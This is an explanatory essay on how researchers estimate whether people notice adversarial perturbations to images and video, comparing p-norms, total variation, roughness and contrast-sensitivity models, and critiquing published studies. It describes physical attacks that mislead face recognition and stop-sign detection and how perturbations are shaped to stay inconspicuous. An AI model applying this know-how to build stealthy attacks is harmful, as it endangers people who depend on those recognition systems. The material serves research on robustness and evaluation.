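# Roughness, thickness and smoothness as measures of whether people notice adversarial perturbations

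## Why estimate visibility with a formula instead of asking people?

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image or video meant to make a machine-learning model err. The model is usually a classifier, a program that assigns its input a label such as "panda" or "juggling balls". If x is the original and δ is the perturbation, the altered version is x + δ. The attack works if the classifier labels x correctly and x + δ incorrectly. Researchers have known since about 2014 that δ can be too faint for a person to notice.

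Researchers disagree about whether an adversarial example must, by definition, involve a faint change. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, gives the common definition, which requires the perturbed input x + δ to lie within a fixed distance ε of the original input x. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, include any input an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, however obvious the tampering.

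Visibility matters because a person who notices an attack might stop it. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) point out that the demand for small changes assumes an "inspector" who picks out suspicious items before they reach the classifier. In *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision*, Wei, Tang and colleagues (2022) list stealthiness as a requirement for attacks on physical objects, alongside effectiveness and robustness, because otherwise a victim or defender will discover the attack before it succeeds.

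Some researchers doubt that attackers often face such a person. Borji objects that nobody can police every input to a system that runs at scale. A service that verifies millions of faces, for example, exists so that no one has to look at them. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service that an attacker could fool only with an indistinguishable change, and they found no compelling case. Someone who streams a pirated boxing match can crop the video oddly to get past a copyright filter, because the audience will put up with it. An attacker who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over. These are objections to treating invisibility as a strict requirement, but it can still be an advantage. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that a less distinguishable attack is easier to deny and may run for longer before anyone finds it. Some of their scenarios also include an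 inspector, such as the guards who patrol an area where cameras check faces against a list of banned people.

### The cost of asking

The direct way to learn whether people notice a perturbation is to show it to them. Sen and colleagues showed people three photographs, each altered in ten ways. They paid 68 online participants $5 each for 34 trials, which took 33 minutes on average. Four trials checked whether participants were paying attention, and only 42 people's answers were usable after these checks. In *SCOOTER*, a standard procedure for such studies, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) estimate that testing one attack costs about £215. Each participant spends about 18 minutes on 106 images, and the researchers had to invite 102 people to get 50 usable participants for one attack.

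A research group can ask people to judge a finished attack, but asking them throughout its construction would take too long. At each step, the optimiser, the program that searches for δ, calculates how the outcome would change if each number in δ moved slightly, then adjusts them all. Pony, Naeh and Mannor (2020) fooled video classifiers by adding a uniform tint to each frame. In one run described in their paper, *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks*, the label flipped at step 40, and the program kept shrinking the perturbation until about step 600. They repeated the search for hundreds of videos. At the pace of the SCOOTER participants, roughly ten seconds an image, one person would need an hour and forty minutes to judge a single frame from every step of that one run.

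Asking people is slow, but the bigger obstacle is probably that an answer such as "yes, I can see it" doesn't show an optimiser how to change the image. A formula with a derivative gives the optimiser a direction for every number in the image at once, and a colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels, the size Sen and colleagues used, contains 268,203 numbers. There is also no efficient way to compute the true perceptual distance between two images, as *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) acknowledges. Researchers therefore use a proxy, a computed quantity that takes the place of a test with observers.

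### Penalty and reported metric

During the search the proxy acts as a penalty. The optimiser minimises a sum of the form

c · size(δ) + loss(x + δ),

where the loss falls as the classifier comes closer to the wrong answer and the constant c sets how heavily size counts. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) traces this form back to the first attacks of the kind. Many attackers use a cap instead: δ may be anything at all, provided its size stays below ε.

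After the search, researchers report the proxy in a results table, and readers use it to judge how visible the attack is. The survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) lists four such metrics under imperceptibility, including a signal-to-noise ratio and a comparison of a neural network's inner layers, and says that researchers "sometimes" also run human studies.

The penalty used in optimisation can differ from the reported metric. Pony and colleagues, for example, penalise squared values but report averages of absolute values. A tint of 10 units in one frame and a tint of 1 unit in each of ten frames have the same average absolute size, but their squares add up to 100 and 10. The penalty therefore discourages the single strong tint far more than one would expect from the reported figure.

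When the same formula serves as both the penalty and the metric, it runs into Goodhart's law, which Gilmer and colleagues also cite. The law says that a metric stops being useful once people optimise for it. A search that minimises the formula's score will find perturbations that score low, even if people can see them, so the low figure in the table is mainly evidence that the search worked.

### Measures of size and change

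Most of these proxies are p-norms, which measure the total size of a perturbation and ignore where in the image the changes lie. If δ consists of the numbers δ₁ to δₙ, one for each colour value of each pixel, then

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p).

For p = 1, the norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and for p = 2 it is ordinary straight-line distance. As p grows, the largest change dominates, and the ∞-norm is that largest change. The 0-norm is defined separately as the number of entries that differ from zero, though some authors count altered pixels instead of altered colour values. We can compare two perturbations of an image with four grey pixels, one that brightens all four by 2 levels and one that brightens a single pixel by 4.

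| Perturbation | p = 0 | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The single bright pixel is the smaller change for p = 0 and p = 1 and the larger one for p = ∞, while for p = 2 the two changes are the same size. Moving the pixel from a patch of grass to an animal's eye changes none of these values. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255, and papers give a cap on the ∞-norm either in those levels or as a fraction of 255, so ε = 8 and ε = 8/255 are the same cap.

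Researchers choose p partly for mathematical convenience. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains that the 0-norm has no usable derivative and the ∞-norm is only partly differentiable, so attacks that minimise them need extra techniques. Habit seems to play a larger part. Sen and colleagues found that 27 of the 32 papers they surveyed used p-norms on pixels. Half of the 27 did so because earlier papers had, a fifth assumed without evidence that p-norms match human perception, and the rest gave no reason. When Sen and colleagues tested observers, no p-norm matched what people noticed.

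Other measures describe how a perturbation varies over space or time. Total variation (TV) is the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels, so a low value means a spatially smooth pattern. Thickness is the mean absolute size of a video perturbation as a percentage of the pixel range. It is unrelated to the "boundary thickness" of *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models* (2020), which is a property of a classifier. Roughness is the mean absolute change of a video perturbation from one frame to the next, also as a percentage of the pixel range.

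One perturbation can be thicker than another but less rough. Pony and colleagues attacked one video of a juggler twice. Penalising only thickness produced a perturbation with a thickness of 2.97% and a roughness of 4.84%. Penalising only roughness produced one with a thickness of 7.45% and a roughness of 2.20%. They call the smoother version less noticeable, although it is two and a half times as thick. They may well be right, but they relied on their own viewing of the clips and ran no test with observers.

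### Terms from the study of vision

Vision scientists instead describe a faint pattern by its contrast, which is the size of its light variation relative to the average light level. Stripes that vary between 90 and 110 units of light around an average of 100 have a contrast of 0.1. The detection threshold is the lowest contrast at which an observer detects the pattern at a stated rate. The definition needs a rate because the share of correct answers rises gradually with contrast. Tardif, Watson and colleagues (2021), in *The Curve Visible on the Campbell-Robson Chart*, set the rate at 82% correct in a task where guessing would yield 50%. Contrast sensitivity is one divided by the threshold, so an observer with a threshold of 0.005 has a sensitivity of 200.

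A just noticeable difference (JND) is the smallest change that an observer detects at a stated rate, such as 75% correct. Sen and colleagues used a looser version. Their participants strengthened a perturbation with the arrow keys until the picture looked just noticeably different to them, so each participant decided what counted as noticing.

Spatial frequency is the fineness of a pattern, measured in cycles per degree of visual angle. One cycle is a light stripe plus a dark one, and a centimetre seen from 57 centimetres away spans about one degree. Tardif and colleagues give the border between sand and water on a beach as an example of coarse, low-frequency information, and the pole of a parasol several metres away as an example of fine, high-frequency information. Temporal frequency is the number of cycles per second, measured in hertz (Hz). A tint that alternates between lighter and darker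 on every frame of a 25-frame-per-second video flickers at 12.5 Hz, because a full cycle takes two frames.

The threshold changes with both frequencies. According to *castleCSF* (Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2024), it also depends on the brightness of the background, the size of the pattern and its distance from the point of gaze. A single study can usually vary only two or three of these conditions, so Ashraf and colleagues had to combine 18 sets of measurements. Measuring just five thresholds for one observer takes at least 200 trials with an efficient method and 500 with a simpler one, according to Tardif and colleagues. A p-norm doesn't account for any of the conditions that affect the threshold. If a viewer steps back to twice the distance, every spatial frequency in the perturbation doubles, but its norm stays the same.

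### Unseen, ignored or suspected

A threshold marks where a change becomes visible, but an attacker may care more about how the observer interprets it. The observer may miss the change, see it and think nothing of it, or see it and suspect tampering. Gilmer and colleagues make a similar distinction between perturbations that nobody can tell from the original and inputs that merely look like something real. Authors often use the word "imperceptible" without separating these cases.

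Some studies do isolate perturbations that people don't notice. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) perturbs people's photographs to protect them from image generators that can learn a face from a few examples. Twenty-six volunteers saw each original beside its altered copy and said which was altered, or that the two were the same. When the perturbation was capped at 4/255, the volunteers did no better than chance.

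A change can also be visible without causing alarm. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) had 121 participants judge altered traffic signs, some of which carried elements such as pandas. These additions were easy to see, but the signs counted as stealthy because they resembled everyday artwork. Pony and colleagues allow for the same outcome in video, where a viewer may see the picture flicker without connecting it with an attack. In both cases, a large p-norm or high roughness would not show that the change seemed harmless to viewers.

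How suspicious people are depends partly on the test itself. In the *IAP* (2025) study, 28 people with a background in machine learning compared clean images with copies containing a small adversarial patch. They picked out the altered copy 4.2% of the time for the new method and 94.5% of the time for an older one. A few answered that both images were adversarial, which the researchers attributed to suspicion building up over repeated comparisons.

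The wording of the question can blur or hide these outcomes. Participants in the user study of *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026) gave each image one score from 1 to 5, where a high score meant a conspicuous perturbation that also spoiled the picture. Someone who clearly saw a harmless shift in the lighting had no suitable score to give. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), ten participants were told that half of 40 images were perturbed and were asked to select the 20 most perturbed. All 40 were actually perturbed, ten by each of four attacks with the same cap of 16 levels. People selected one attack's images 84% of the time, another's 54%, and those of the remaining two about 30%. Since everyone had to select half the images, these rates average about 50% regardless of what anyone saw. They rank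 the attacks but don't show how often an unprompted viewer would notice any of them.

Fazlija and colleagues come closer to the inspector's situation. Their participants see one image at a time, without the original beside it, and rate it from "definitely modified" (−2) to "definitely real" (+2). An attack passes if its images score within 0.2 points of real ones on average. All six attacks they tested failed. These attacks recolour or regenerate images without any cap on pixel changes, and the best averaged −0.52, against 0.59 for real photographs. But the participants knew some of the images were altered and had just practised spotting alterations. Gilmer and colleagues stress that what people notice depends on how long they have and whether they are motivated to look. A guard who expects nothing unusual has less reason to look than a paid participant.

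## How is the smoothness of a still perturbation measured?

The usual measure of smoothness is total variation (TV), which compares neighbouring pixels. Unlike a p-norm, it therefore depends on how the changes are arranged. Attackers took TV from image restoration, where it was used to clean up noisy photographs, not to predict what people notice.

### From noisy photographs to eyeglass frames

Rudin, Osher and Fatemi (1992), in *Nonlinear total variation based noise removal algorithms*, treated a noisy picture as a clean picture plus random speckle. Their program finds the picture with the lowest TV that has the same average brightness as the noisy one and differs from it by about as much as the speckle would. Speckle makes neighbouring pixels differ all over the picture, so removing it greatly lowers the TV. An object's outline adds much less, because only the pixels along it differ, and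 the program can leave it sharp. Most earlier methods minimised squared quantities, which made the equations easy to solve, but Rudin and colleagues thought the results disappointing. They judged largely by eye, and they admitted that the better look of their approach on a screen might be "at least partly psychological".

A picture with low TV tends to consist of flat patches with borders that can be perfectly sharp, so "smooth" has a looser sense here than in everyday use.

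Researchers first used TV to remove one kind of random noise and later applied it to many other imaging problems (Getreuer, 2012). In *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014) used it to study what a neural network retains of a picture. They took the numbers that a network computes from a photograph and searched for a picture that yields the same numbers. Many different pictures do, so they added TV as a penalty to steer the search towards those that resemble photographs. A separate penalty kept the pixel values within a normal range.

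*Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016) took TV from Mahendran and Vedaldi for an attack on face recognition. Sharif and colleagues printed coloured patterns on eyeglass frames so that a program would misidentify the wearer. The frames covered about 6.5% of the face image. They chose the pattern by minimising the sum of the classifier's loss, 0.15 times the TV, and 0.25 times a score for colours that the printer couldn't reproduce. They wanted low TV partly because real objects consist of patches in which colour changes gradually, so a smooth pattern is easier to pass off as ordinary frames. They also expected a camera to miss extreme differences between adjacent pixels. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) cites seven later studies that adopted the TV penalty.

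### Absolute, square-root and squared TV

Authors use the name "total variation" for three different formulas. For each pixel, let a be the difference between it and the pixel below, and b the difference between it and the pixel to its right. With Σ standing for the sum over all pixels,

absolute TV = Σ (|a| + |b|),

square-root TV = Σ √(a² + b²),

squared TV = Σ (a² + b²).

Pixels in the last row have no neighbour below, and those in the last column have none to the right, so the missing differences count as zero. A colour image has one such sum for each colour channel, and the measure is their total.

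Suppose three perturbations each change every pixel of a 4-by-4 grey image by 2 levels. A tint adds 2 to all sixteen pixels. A split adds 2 to the left half and subtracts 2 from the right half. A checkerboard alternates between +2 and −2 from each pixel to the next.

| Perturbation | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = ∞ | Absolute TV | Square-root TV | Squared TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tint | 32 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
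| Split | 32 | 8 | 2 | 16 | 16 | 64 |
| Checkerboard | 32 | 8 | 2 | 96 | 74.9 | 384 |

Each p-norm has the same value for all three perturbations, because every pixel changes by the same amount, but their TVs differ. The image contains 24 pairs of neighbouring pixels, twelve side by side and twelve one above the other. In the tint, no pair differs, so the TV is 0. In the split, only the four pairs that straddle the dividing line differ, each by 4 levels, so the TV is 16. In the checkerboard, all 24 pairs differ by 4 levels, so the TV is 96.

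Absolute TV adds up the sizes of all the rises and falls along the rows and columns, however sudden they are. A row of pixels that climbs from 0 to 4 contributes 4, whether it climbs in one jump or in four steps of 1. Squared TV gives 16 for the jump and 4 for the steps, so it penalizes an abrupt change more than a gradual one of the same total size.

For each pixel, square-root TV adds the length of the long side of a right-angled triangle whose short sides are a and b. A pixel that differs by 3 from one neighbour and by 4 from the other contributes 5, compared with 7 for absolute TV and 25 for squared TV. The square-root value measures how steep the slope is at that pixel, regardless of its direction. Absolute TV also depends on direction, and a diagonal slope scores about 41% more than an equally steep one along a row. Within a single row, the square-root and absolute forms give the same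 value, so neither penalises a sudden jump more than a gradual climb of the same height.

Mahendran and Vedaldi raised the square-root expression at each pixel to an adjustable power β, so that β = 1 gives square-root TV and β = 2 gives squared TV. With β = 1, isolated spikes appeared in some of their reconstructed pictures. Square-root TV penalizes a sharp change no more than a gradual one, so the search could keep the total low by packing the change around a few small spots with short outlines. With β = 2 the spikes went away, but the picture looked washed out because squared TV heavily penalizes real edges. Powers below 1 fit the brightness differences in natural photographs better than β = 1 does, yet they made the spikes worse, so matching natural images in this one statistic was evidently not enough to make a picture look natural.

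The three forms share a name, so a TV value from one paper often can't be compared with one from another. Some papers also divide by the number of pixels, which reduces the checkerboard's squared TV from 384 to 24.

All three forms also grow with the strength of the perturbation. If the split changes pixels by 14 levels instead of 2, it still has only one edge, but its absolute TV is 112, higher than the faint checkerboard's 96. A tint has a TV of zero even at 100 levels. A low value can mean that a perturbation is smooth, weak, or both, so TV should be used with a measure of size.

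### The perturbation or the finished image

An attacker can compute TV on the perturbation δ or on the finished image x + δ, and one can rise while the other falls. Suppose the 4 by 4 photograph is dark on the left (100) and lighter on the right (110), so its absolute TV is 40. The split perturbation has a TV of 16, but adding it changes the two halves to 102 and 108 and lowers the TV of the finished image to 24. Reversing the signs of the split changes the halves to 98 and 112 and raises the TV of the finished image to 56, while the perturbation's TV remains 16.

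A smoothness penalty on the finished image rewards an attacker for flattening the photograph's own edges and texture. For this reason, Dabouei, Soleymani and colleagues (2020) smooth the perturbation in *SmoothFool*, and they warn that smoothing the finished image can destroy its structure. Sharif and colleagues also apply total variation (TV) to the perturbation.

*Just Noticeable Difference for Machine Perception and Generation of Regularized Adversarial Images* (Akan, Akbas and Yarman Vural, 2021) applies squared TV to the finished image. Akan and colleagues reason that a pixel in a natural image usually resembles its neighbours, so penalising differences between neighbouring pixels should keep the result looking natural. They add two other penalties. One is the squared distance from the original, which discourages the search from blurring the photograph, and the other applies to pixel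 values below 0 or above 255. Their stated motive is human perception, and they expect images made with these penalties to agree with it better than images made without them.

The "just noticeable difference" (JND) in their title, however, is defined by the model's errors rather than by human eyesight. They alter an image step by step until the model first gives a wrong label, and call the difference between that image and the original the model's JND. A person might notice the change much earlier or not at all.

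### Printing, cameras and distance

Many of the attackers who minimise TV want the pattern to survive being printed and photographed. Sharif and colleagues first attacked face images in software, where they could alter any pixel on the face. The average change was 1.7 levels, which they thought was probably invisible. When they printed a perturbation and scanned it back in, the average error was 22.9 levels per pixel, more than ten times the change, so such a faint pattern would be lost in the error. Wei and colleagues likewise say that physical attacks in general need strong perturbations because a camera has to pick them up.

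Making a perturbation stronger isn't enough if its pattern is very fine. Dabouei and colleagues explain that printers reproduce fine detail poorly and cameras blur it. A smooth pattern loses less when it is printed and photographed.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, switched from penalising the p-norm of a perturbation to penalising its absolute TV. They wanted YOLO v2, an object detector, to overlook a stop sign. An object detector is a program that finds and labels all the objects in a scene. In their first experiments, they used an earlier attack with the p-norm penalty, which produced very pixelated patterns that worked less well, especially from farther away. With absolute TV, the patterns became smoother and worked at a greater distance. The p-norm probably failed to smooth the patterns because, as in the 4 by 4 example,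 it has the same value for a checkerboard as for a tint.

They then filmed the altered signs while approaching from 30 feet. The detector missed a sign covered by a full poster in 85.6% of frames indoors and 72.5% outdoors, and a sign with two rectangular stickers in 85.0% indoors and 63.5% outdoors. These figures are for the TV version only, so they don't show how much of the success came from the smoothing. The patterns were plainly visible. Eykholt and colleagues meant them to pass for graffiti or odd lighting, and none of the reasons they gave for choosing TV was about how faint the patterns look.

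Other reasons for making perturbations smooth have even less to do with visibility. Dabouei and colleagues found that smooth perturbations more often fooled classifiers other than the one they had attacked. Perturbations computed for one network, VGG16, fooled another, ResNet-101, 12.6% of the time without smoothing and 20.7% after a strong blur, with the same cap on the largest change. Smooth perturbations also got past defences that work by removing fine noise. Dabouei and colleagues suggest that an attacker could disguise a smooth perturbation as a shadow, so it wouldn't need to be imperceptible. They also state that smooth changes are less perceptible than noisy ones, but they didn't test this with observers.

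### Penalties that apply only in some places

Ordinary TV penalises every difference between neighbouring pixels from the first step of the search. Singh, Araki and Kakizaki (2022), in *Powerful Physical Adversarial Examples Against Practical Face Recognition Systems*, argue that this rules out too many useful patterns too early. Ordinary TV also treats differences too small to see in the same way as obvious ones. In their version, a pair of neighbouring pixels counts only if both have moved away from a reference value by more than a threshold. The search can therefore make small changes without penalty and has to smooth only the areas where the changes are large. Each pixel can have its own threshold, so the penalty can be stricter in some parts of the pattern than in others.

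Singh and colleagues tested the idea on printed face photographs with an adversarial eyeglass pattern. The average success rate was 1.17 times that of conventional methods when the attacker knew the face-recognition model and 1.97 times when the attacker didn't. These success rates don't show whether the patterns looked any better, and the threshold makes the penalty a worse guide to appearance in at least one case. Suppose one pixel has changed by 50 levels and its four neighbours by 5, and the threshold is 10. Absolute TV is 180 for the four differences around that pixel. The thresholded penalty is zero because no pair has both pixels above the threshold, so a scattering of isolated bright dots could also score zero.

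Position also matters when a perturbation covers only part of the picture. Eykholt and colleagues use a mask to set the perturbation to zero outside the poster or stickers, then compute TV. If the 4 by 4 tint lies within a larger, unaltered picture, sixteen pairs of neighbours straddle its border and differ by 2 levels each. Its absolute TV is then 32 instead of zero, twice that of the split in the earlier table. Counting the border can therefore change which of two patches has the lower TV.

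Lian, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Attack Anything*, changed the smoothness penalty again for patterns that fill the background behind an object and leave the object unchanged. They used what they call an "adaptive bi-directional" smooth loss for the usual reason, that imaging devices can't properly capture large differences between adjacent pixels. Other researchers use the content of the photograph to decide where a perturbation must be smooth.

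### Measuring smoothness with a blur

A different way to measure smoothness is to blur the perturbation and see how much it changes. A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, and a smooth pattern hardly changes under such averaging. Dabouei and colleagues define the roughness of a still perturbation as

Ω = ‖δ − blurred δ‖₂²,

the sum of the squared differences between the perturbation and its blurred copy. (This is roughness across a single image, unlike the frame-to-frame roughness of a video.) A tint comes through the blur unchanged, so its Ω is zero. In a large checkerboard, the blur averages +2 and −2 to almost nothing, so nearly the whole pattern counts as rough.

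The choice of blur determines what counts as fine detail. A wide blur removes patterns that a narrow one would keep, so the same perturbation can be smooth or rough depending on the blur's width. TV has no such setting and always compares immediate neighbours.

Like TV, Ω shrinks when the perturbation gets weaker. Dabouei and colleagues correct for this by also reporting Ω divided by the squared 2-norm of δ, which gives the share of the perturbation that consists of fine detail. They compared their attack with DeepFool, which looks for a perturbation with a very small 2-norm. On ordinary photographs and the VGG16 network, fine detail made up about 87% of the perturbation for DeepFool and 5% for their own attack. Their smoother perturbations were also larger, with an average 2-norm of 0.58, compared with 0.25 for DeepFool.

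Smoothing a perturbation with a blur about as wide as the picture leaves something close to a constant added to each colour channel. On CIFAR-10, whose photographs are only 32 pixels wide, perturbations smoothed this much still changed the classifier's answer for half of the pictures. Their total variation (TV) is close to zero even though every pixel has changed.

### The 2026 study of sparsity and smoothness

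In February 2026, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang asked in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* whether the choice of p affects how smooth a perturbation is. Attackers usually cap the 1-norm, the 2-norm or the ∞-norm, but p can also take values in between, and Duhme and colleagues tested values from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.05. They wanted perturbations that are smooth and also sparse, meaning that most of the change falls on a few pixels. These aims conflict because changing a single pixel creates an abrupt jump, and a perfectly smooth perturbation, such as an even tint, changes every pixel.

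They introduced three measures of smoothness, each with higher values for smoother patterns:

- **Gaussian smoothing.** They blur the perturbation at ten strengths and record how far it moves from its original values each time. The score is minus a weighted average of these changes, in which stronger blurs count for less.
- **Low-pass filtering.** This works in the same way, except that a filter removes all detail finer than a cutoff, and the cutoff becomes coarser at each of the ten steps.
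- **Taylor approximation.** They predict each pixel from the values and slopes at its neighbours, as if the pattern continued in a straight line. The score is minus the 2-norm of the prediction errors.

The Taylor measure and TV can give different results. If a perturbation brightens steadily from left to right, its Taylor score is zero (ignoring the borders), because each pixel's value matches the prediction from its neighbours. Its TV is above zero, because neighbouring pixels have different values.

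Smoothness measures for adversarial attacks predate the work of Duhme and colleagues, who write that to their knowledge nobody had studied such measures. Sharif and colleagues had used TV, which Duhme and colleagues never mention, on a perturbation ten years earlier. The Gaussian measure is also close to the roughness that Dabouei and colleagues defined in 2020, but it uses several blurs instead of one.

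Duhme and colleagues measured sparsity with the Gini index and the Hoyer measure, both of which already existed. The Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality, is high when a few pixels hold most of the change. The Hoyer measure compares the 1-norm with the 2-norm and runs from 0, when all pixels change equally, to 1, when only one changes. They preferred these to a count of altered pixels because they considered very small changes imperceptible anyway, an assumption that may be right but that they didn't check.

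The experiments covered nine image classifiers. Five were convolutional networks (ResNet-18, ResNet-50, ResNet-101, VGG-16 and VGG-19), which scan an image with small filters. Four were transformers (ViT-B/16, ViT-B/32, Swin-T v2 and Swin-S v2), which divide an image into patches and relate the patches to one another. Duhme and colleagues trained each classifier on four datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Flowers102 (photographs of flowers) and the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark. They also trained a second version of each classifier to be harder to fool, using adversarial training, in which most of the training images carry perturbations.

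To compare values of p using about equally effective attacks, they adjusted the cap for each value until the classifier's accuracy fell to a third of its normal level. They then rescaled each of the five measures to run from 0 to 1 and chose the value of p whose lowest score was highest.

Smoothness rose with p and levelled off at about p = 1.4. Sparsity peaked at about p = 1.3 and fell most steeply between 1.4 and 1.8, although researchers usually associate sparse perturbations with p = 1. The best compromise between smoothness and sparsity was at a p between 1.3 and 1.5. For convolutional networks, the best p was close to 1.3. For transformers, it varied more and was mostly between 1.4 and 1.5, but for Swin-T v2 it averaged 1.3 after normal training and 1.7 after adversarial training.

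The results near p = 1 are less certain because Duhme and colleagues had to use one attack program for p = 1 and another for every higher value. To check the effect of switching programs, they ran the second one at p = 1.01. The perturbations changed noticeably between 1 and 1.01, and that step is too small for p itself to explain much of the change. The paper is also inconsistent about the direction of the change. In one passage the perturbations at p = 1 are less sparse than those at 1.01 by the Gini and Hoyer measures, and in another they are more sparse.

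Part of the apparent rise in smoothness could also come from weaker perturbations. Unlike the Gini and Hoyer measures, all three smoothness scores as defined depend on the strength of the perturbation, so halving every change also halves the distance from a perfect score. Attacks with different values of p may need different amounts of change to reach the same accuracy. Dividing by the size of the perturbation, as Dabouei and colleagues do, would have separated smoothness from strength.

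Duhme and colleagues set out to study the "structural and perceptual properties" of perturbations, but they measured only the structural ones and tested no observers. They relied on earlier work for the idea that sparse and smooth changes are harder to see. Values of p from 1.3 to 1.5 gave the best compromise between five formulas, but nobody has shown that people notice the resulting perturbations less often than those made with p = 1 or p = 2.

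## Does a smoother perturbation look fainter?

A smoother perturbation often doesn't look fainter. People see stripes of a few cycles per degree best, and finer or much broader stripes need higher contrast to be visible. But total variation (TV) keeps rising as stripes get finer, so if two patterns are equally strong, the one with the higher TV may be harder to see.

### Sensitivity to fine and broad stripes

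Vision scientists measure contrast sensitivity by showing an observer faint stripes on a plain background and finding the threshold at different spatial frequencies. The curve of sensitivity against spatial frequency is a hump. Sensitivity is low for fine stripes partly because the eye's optics blur them. For broad stripes, the cause is lateral inhibition, in which neighbouring nerve cells dampen each other's responses, as Ashraf and colleagues explain in their account of castleCSF. When brightness changes very gradually, neighbouring cells receive almost the same light and largely cancel the change out.

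The spatial frequency at which the eye is most sensitive to contrast shifts with background brightness and pattern size, so published figures differ. The survey *Foveated Rendering* (2022) puts it at 4 to 5 cycles per degree, while the older model in *IllusionPIN* (2017) puts it near 10.

Engineers who design screens often use a formula by Barten, which *Effect of sub-pixel multiplexing on the display quality of LED display* gives in full:

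S(u) = 5200 · exp(−0.0016 u² (1 + 100/L)^0.08) / √[(1 + 144/X² + 0.64 u²) · (63/L^0.83 + 1/(1 − exp(−0.02 u²)))]

Here S is contrast sensitivity, u is spatial frequency in cycles per degree, L is background brightness in candelas per square metre, and X² is the pattern's area in square degrees. For fine stripes, the exponential in the numerator shrinks quickly, which lowers sensitivity. Sensitivity also falls for very broad stripes, because 1 − exp(−0.02 u²) approaches zero and the fraction containing it becomes very large.

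Suppose the screen has a brightness of 100 candelas per square metre, the stripes fill a square 10 degrees across, and the viewer sits where 60 pixels span one degree. If the stripes vary by an amplitude A above and below the average and repeat every P pixels, each cycle rises by 2A and falls by 2A. The absolute differences between neighbouring pixels along a row then add up to 4A per cycle, or 4A/P per pixel on average.

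| Cycles per degree | Pixels per cycle | Mean neighbour difference (A = 1) | Contrast sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 120 | 0.03 | 227 |
| 1 | 60 | 0.07 | 411 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.20 | 655 |
| 4 | 15 | 0.27 | 634 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.67 | 338 |
| 15 | 4 | 1.00 | 190 |
| 30 | 2 | 2.00 | 31 |

Up to about 3 cycles per degree, TV and sensitivity rise together, so TV ranks the broad patterns correctly. Beyond that, TV keeps rising while sensitivity falls. At the same contrast, one-pixel stripes (repeating every two pixels) have 7.5 times the TV of stripes that repeat every 15 pixels, but they need about 20 times the contrast to be visible. When both patterns are just strong enough to see, the fine one therefore has about 150 times the TV of the coarse one.

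On a typical screen, changing the pixel values of a mid-grey area by one level out of 255 changes its light by about 1.7%. Stripes with an amplitude of one level therefore have a contrast of about 0.017. By Barten's formula, the contrast threshold is about 0.0016 for stripes with a 15-pixel cycle and 0.033 for one-pixel stripes. An observer should be able to see the coarse stripes at an amplitude of one level, but the fine ones only at about two levels.

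These thresholds assume a uniform background and an attentive observer, and other sources make weaker claims about the lowest visible contrast. *Image Statistics Predict the Sensitivity of Perceptual Quality Metrics* (2023) puts it only "below 0.005", which is still less than a third of the contrast one level produces.

The curve also flattens at contrasts well above the threshold, so fine and coarse stripes of the same contrast look more alike in strength. The ranking in the table is therefore most useful for faint patterns and less useful for obvious perturbations.

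TV also differs from human vision in how it treats direction and colour. The formula in *A Psychophysically Oriented Saliency Map Prediction Model* (2020) lowers sensitivity to diagonal stripes, whereas absolute TV penalises diagonal slopes more heavily. TV adds the three colour channels with equal weight, although people see fine detail much better in some colours than in others.

In *Resolution limit of the eye*, Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk (2024) measured how much finer a pattern people can see in black and white than in color. They slid a screen closer to and farther from 18 observers to find the finest high-contrast pattern each could detect. The average limit was 94 pixels per degree for black and white, 89 for red and green, and 53 for yellow and violet. So at 60 pixels per degree, an average observer could see high-contrast one-pixel stripes in black and white but not in yellow and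 violet.

### How viewing distance reverses the ranking

Screen makers have long treated 60 pixels per degree as the limit of human vision because it matches the 20/20 line of an eye chart. The measured average is well above that, at 94, and some observers reached 120. Barten's formula gives a similar limit of about 102 pixels per degree for one-pixel stripes. Beyond that, its sensitivity falls below 1, which means the stripes would need a contrast above the maximum of 1 to be visible.

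Moving closer to the screen or enlarging the picture lowers the number of pixels per degree. *CSFlow* (2026), which trains an image generator with weights taken from a contrast sensitivity curve, notes that doubling an image's size has the same effect as halving the viewing distance. Either change shifts every pattern in the image along the curve by the same factor, without changing the curve.

The table below uses the same two sets of stripes, with the visible area kept at 10 by 10 degrees.

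| Pixels per degree | Sensitivity to one-pixel stripes | Sensitivity to stripes with a 15-pixel cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | below 1 | 426 |
| 60 | 31 | 634 |
| 16 | 426 | 431 |
| 8 | 634 | 241 |

From twice the original distance, the fine stripes disappear. At a little over a quarter of that distance, the two patterns are about equally easy to see. At 8 pixels per degree, the fine stripes are more visible by a factor of 2.6, and TV now ranks the two correctly. Each pattern's TV is the same in every row.

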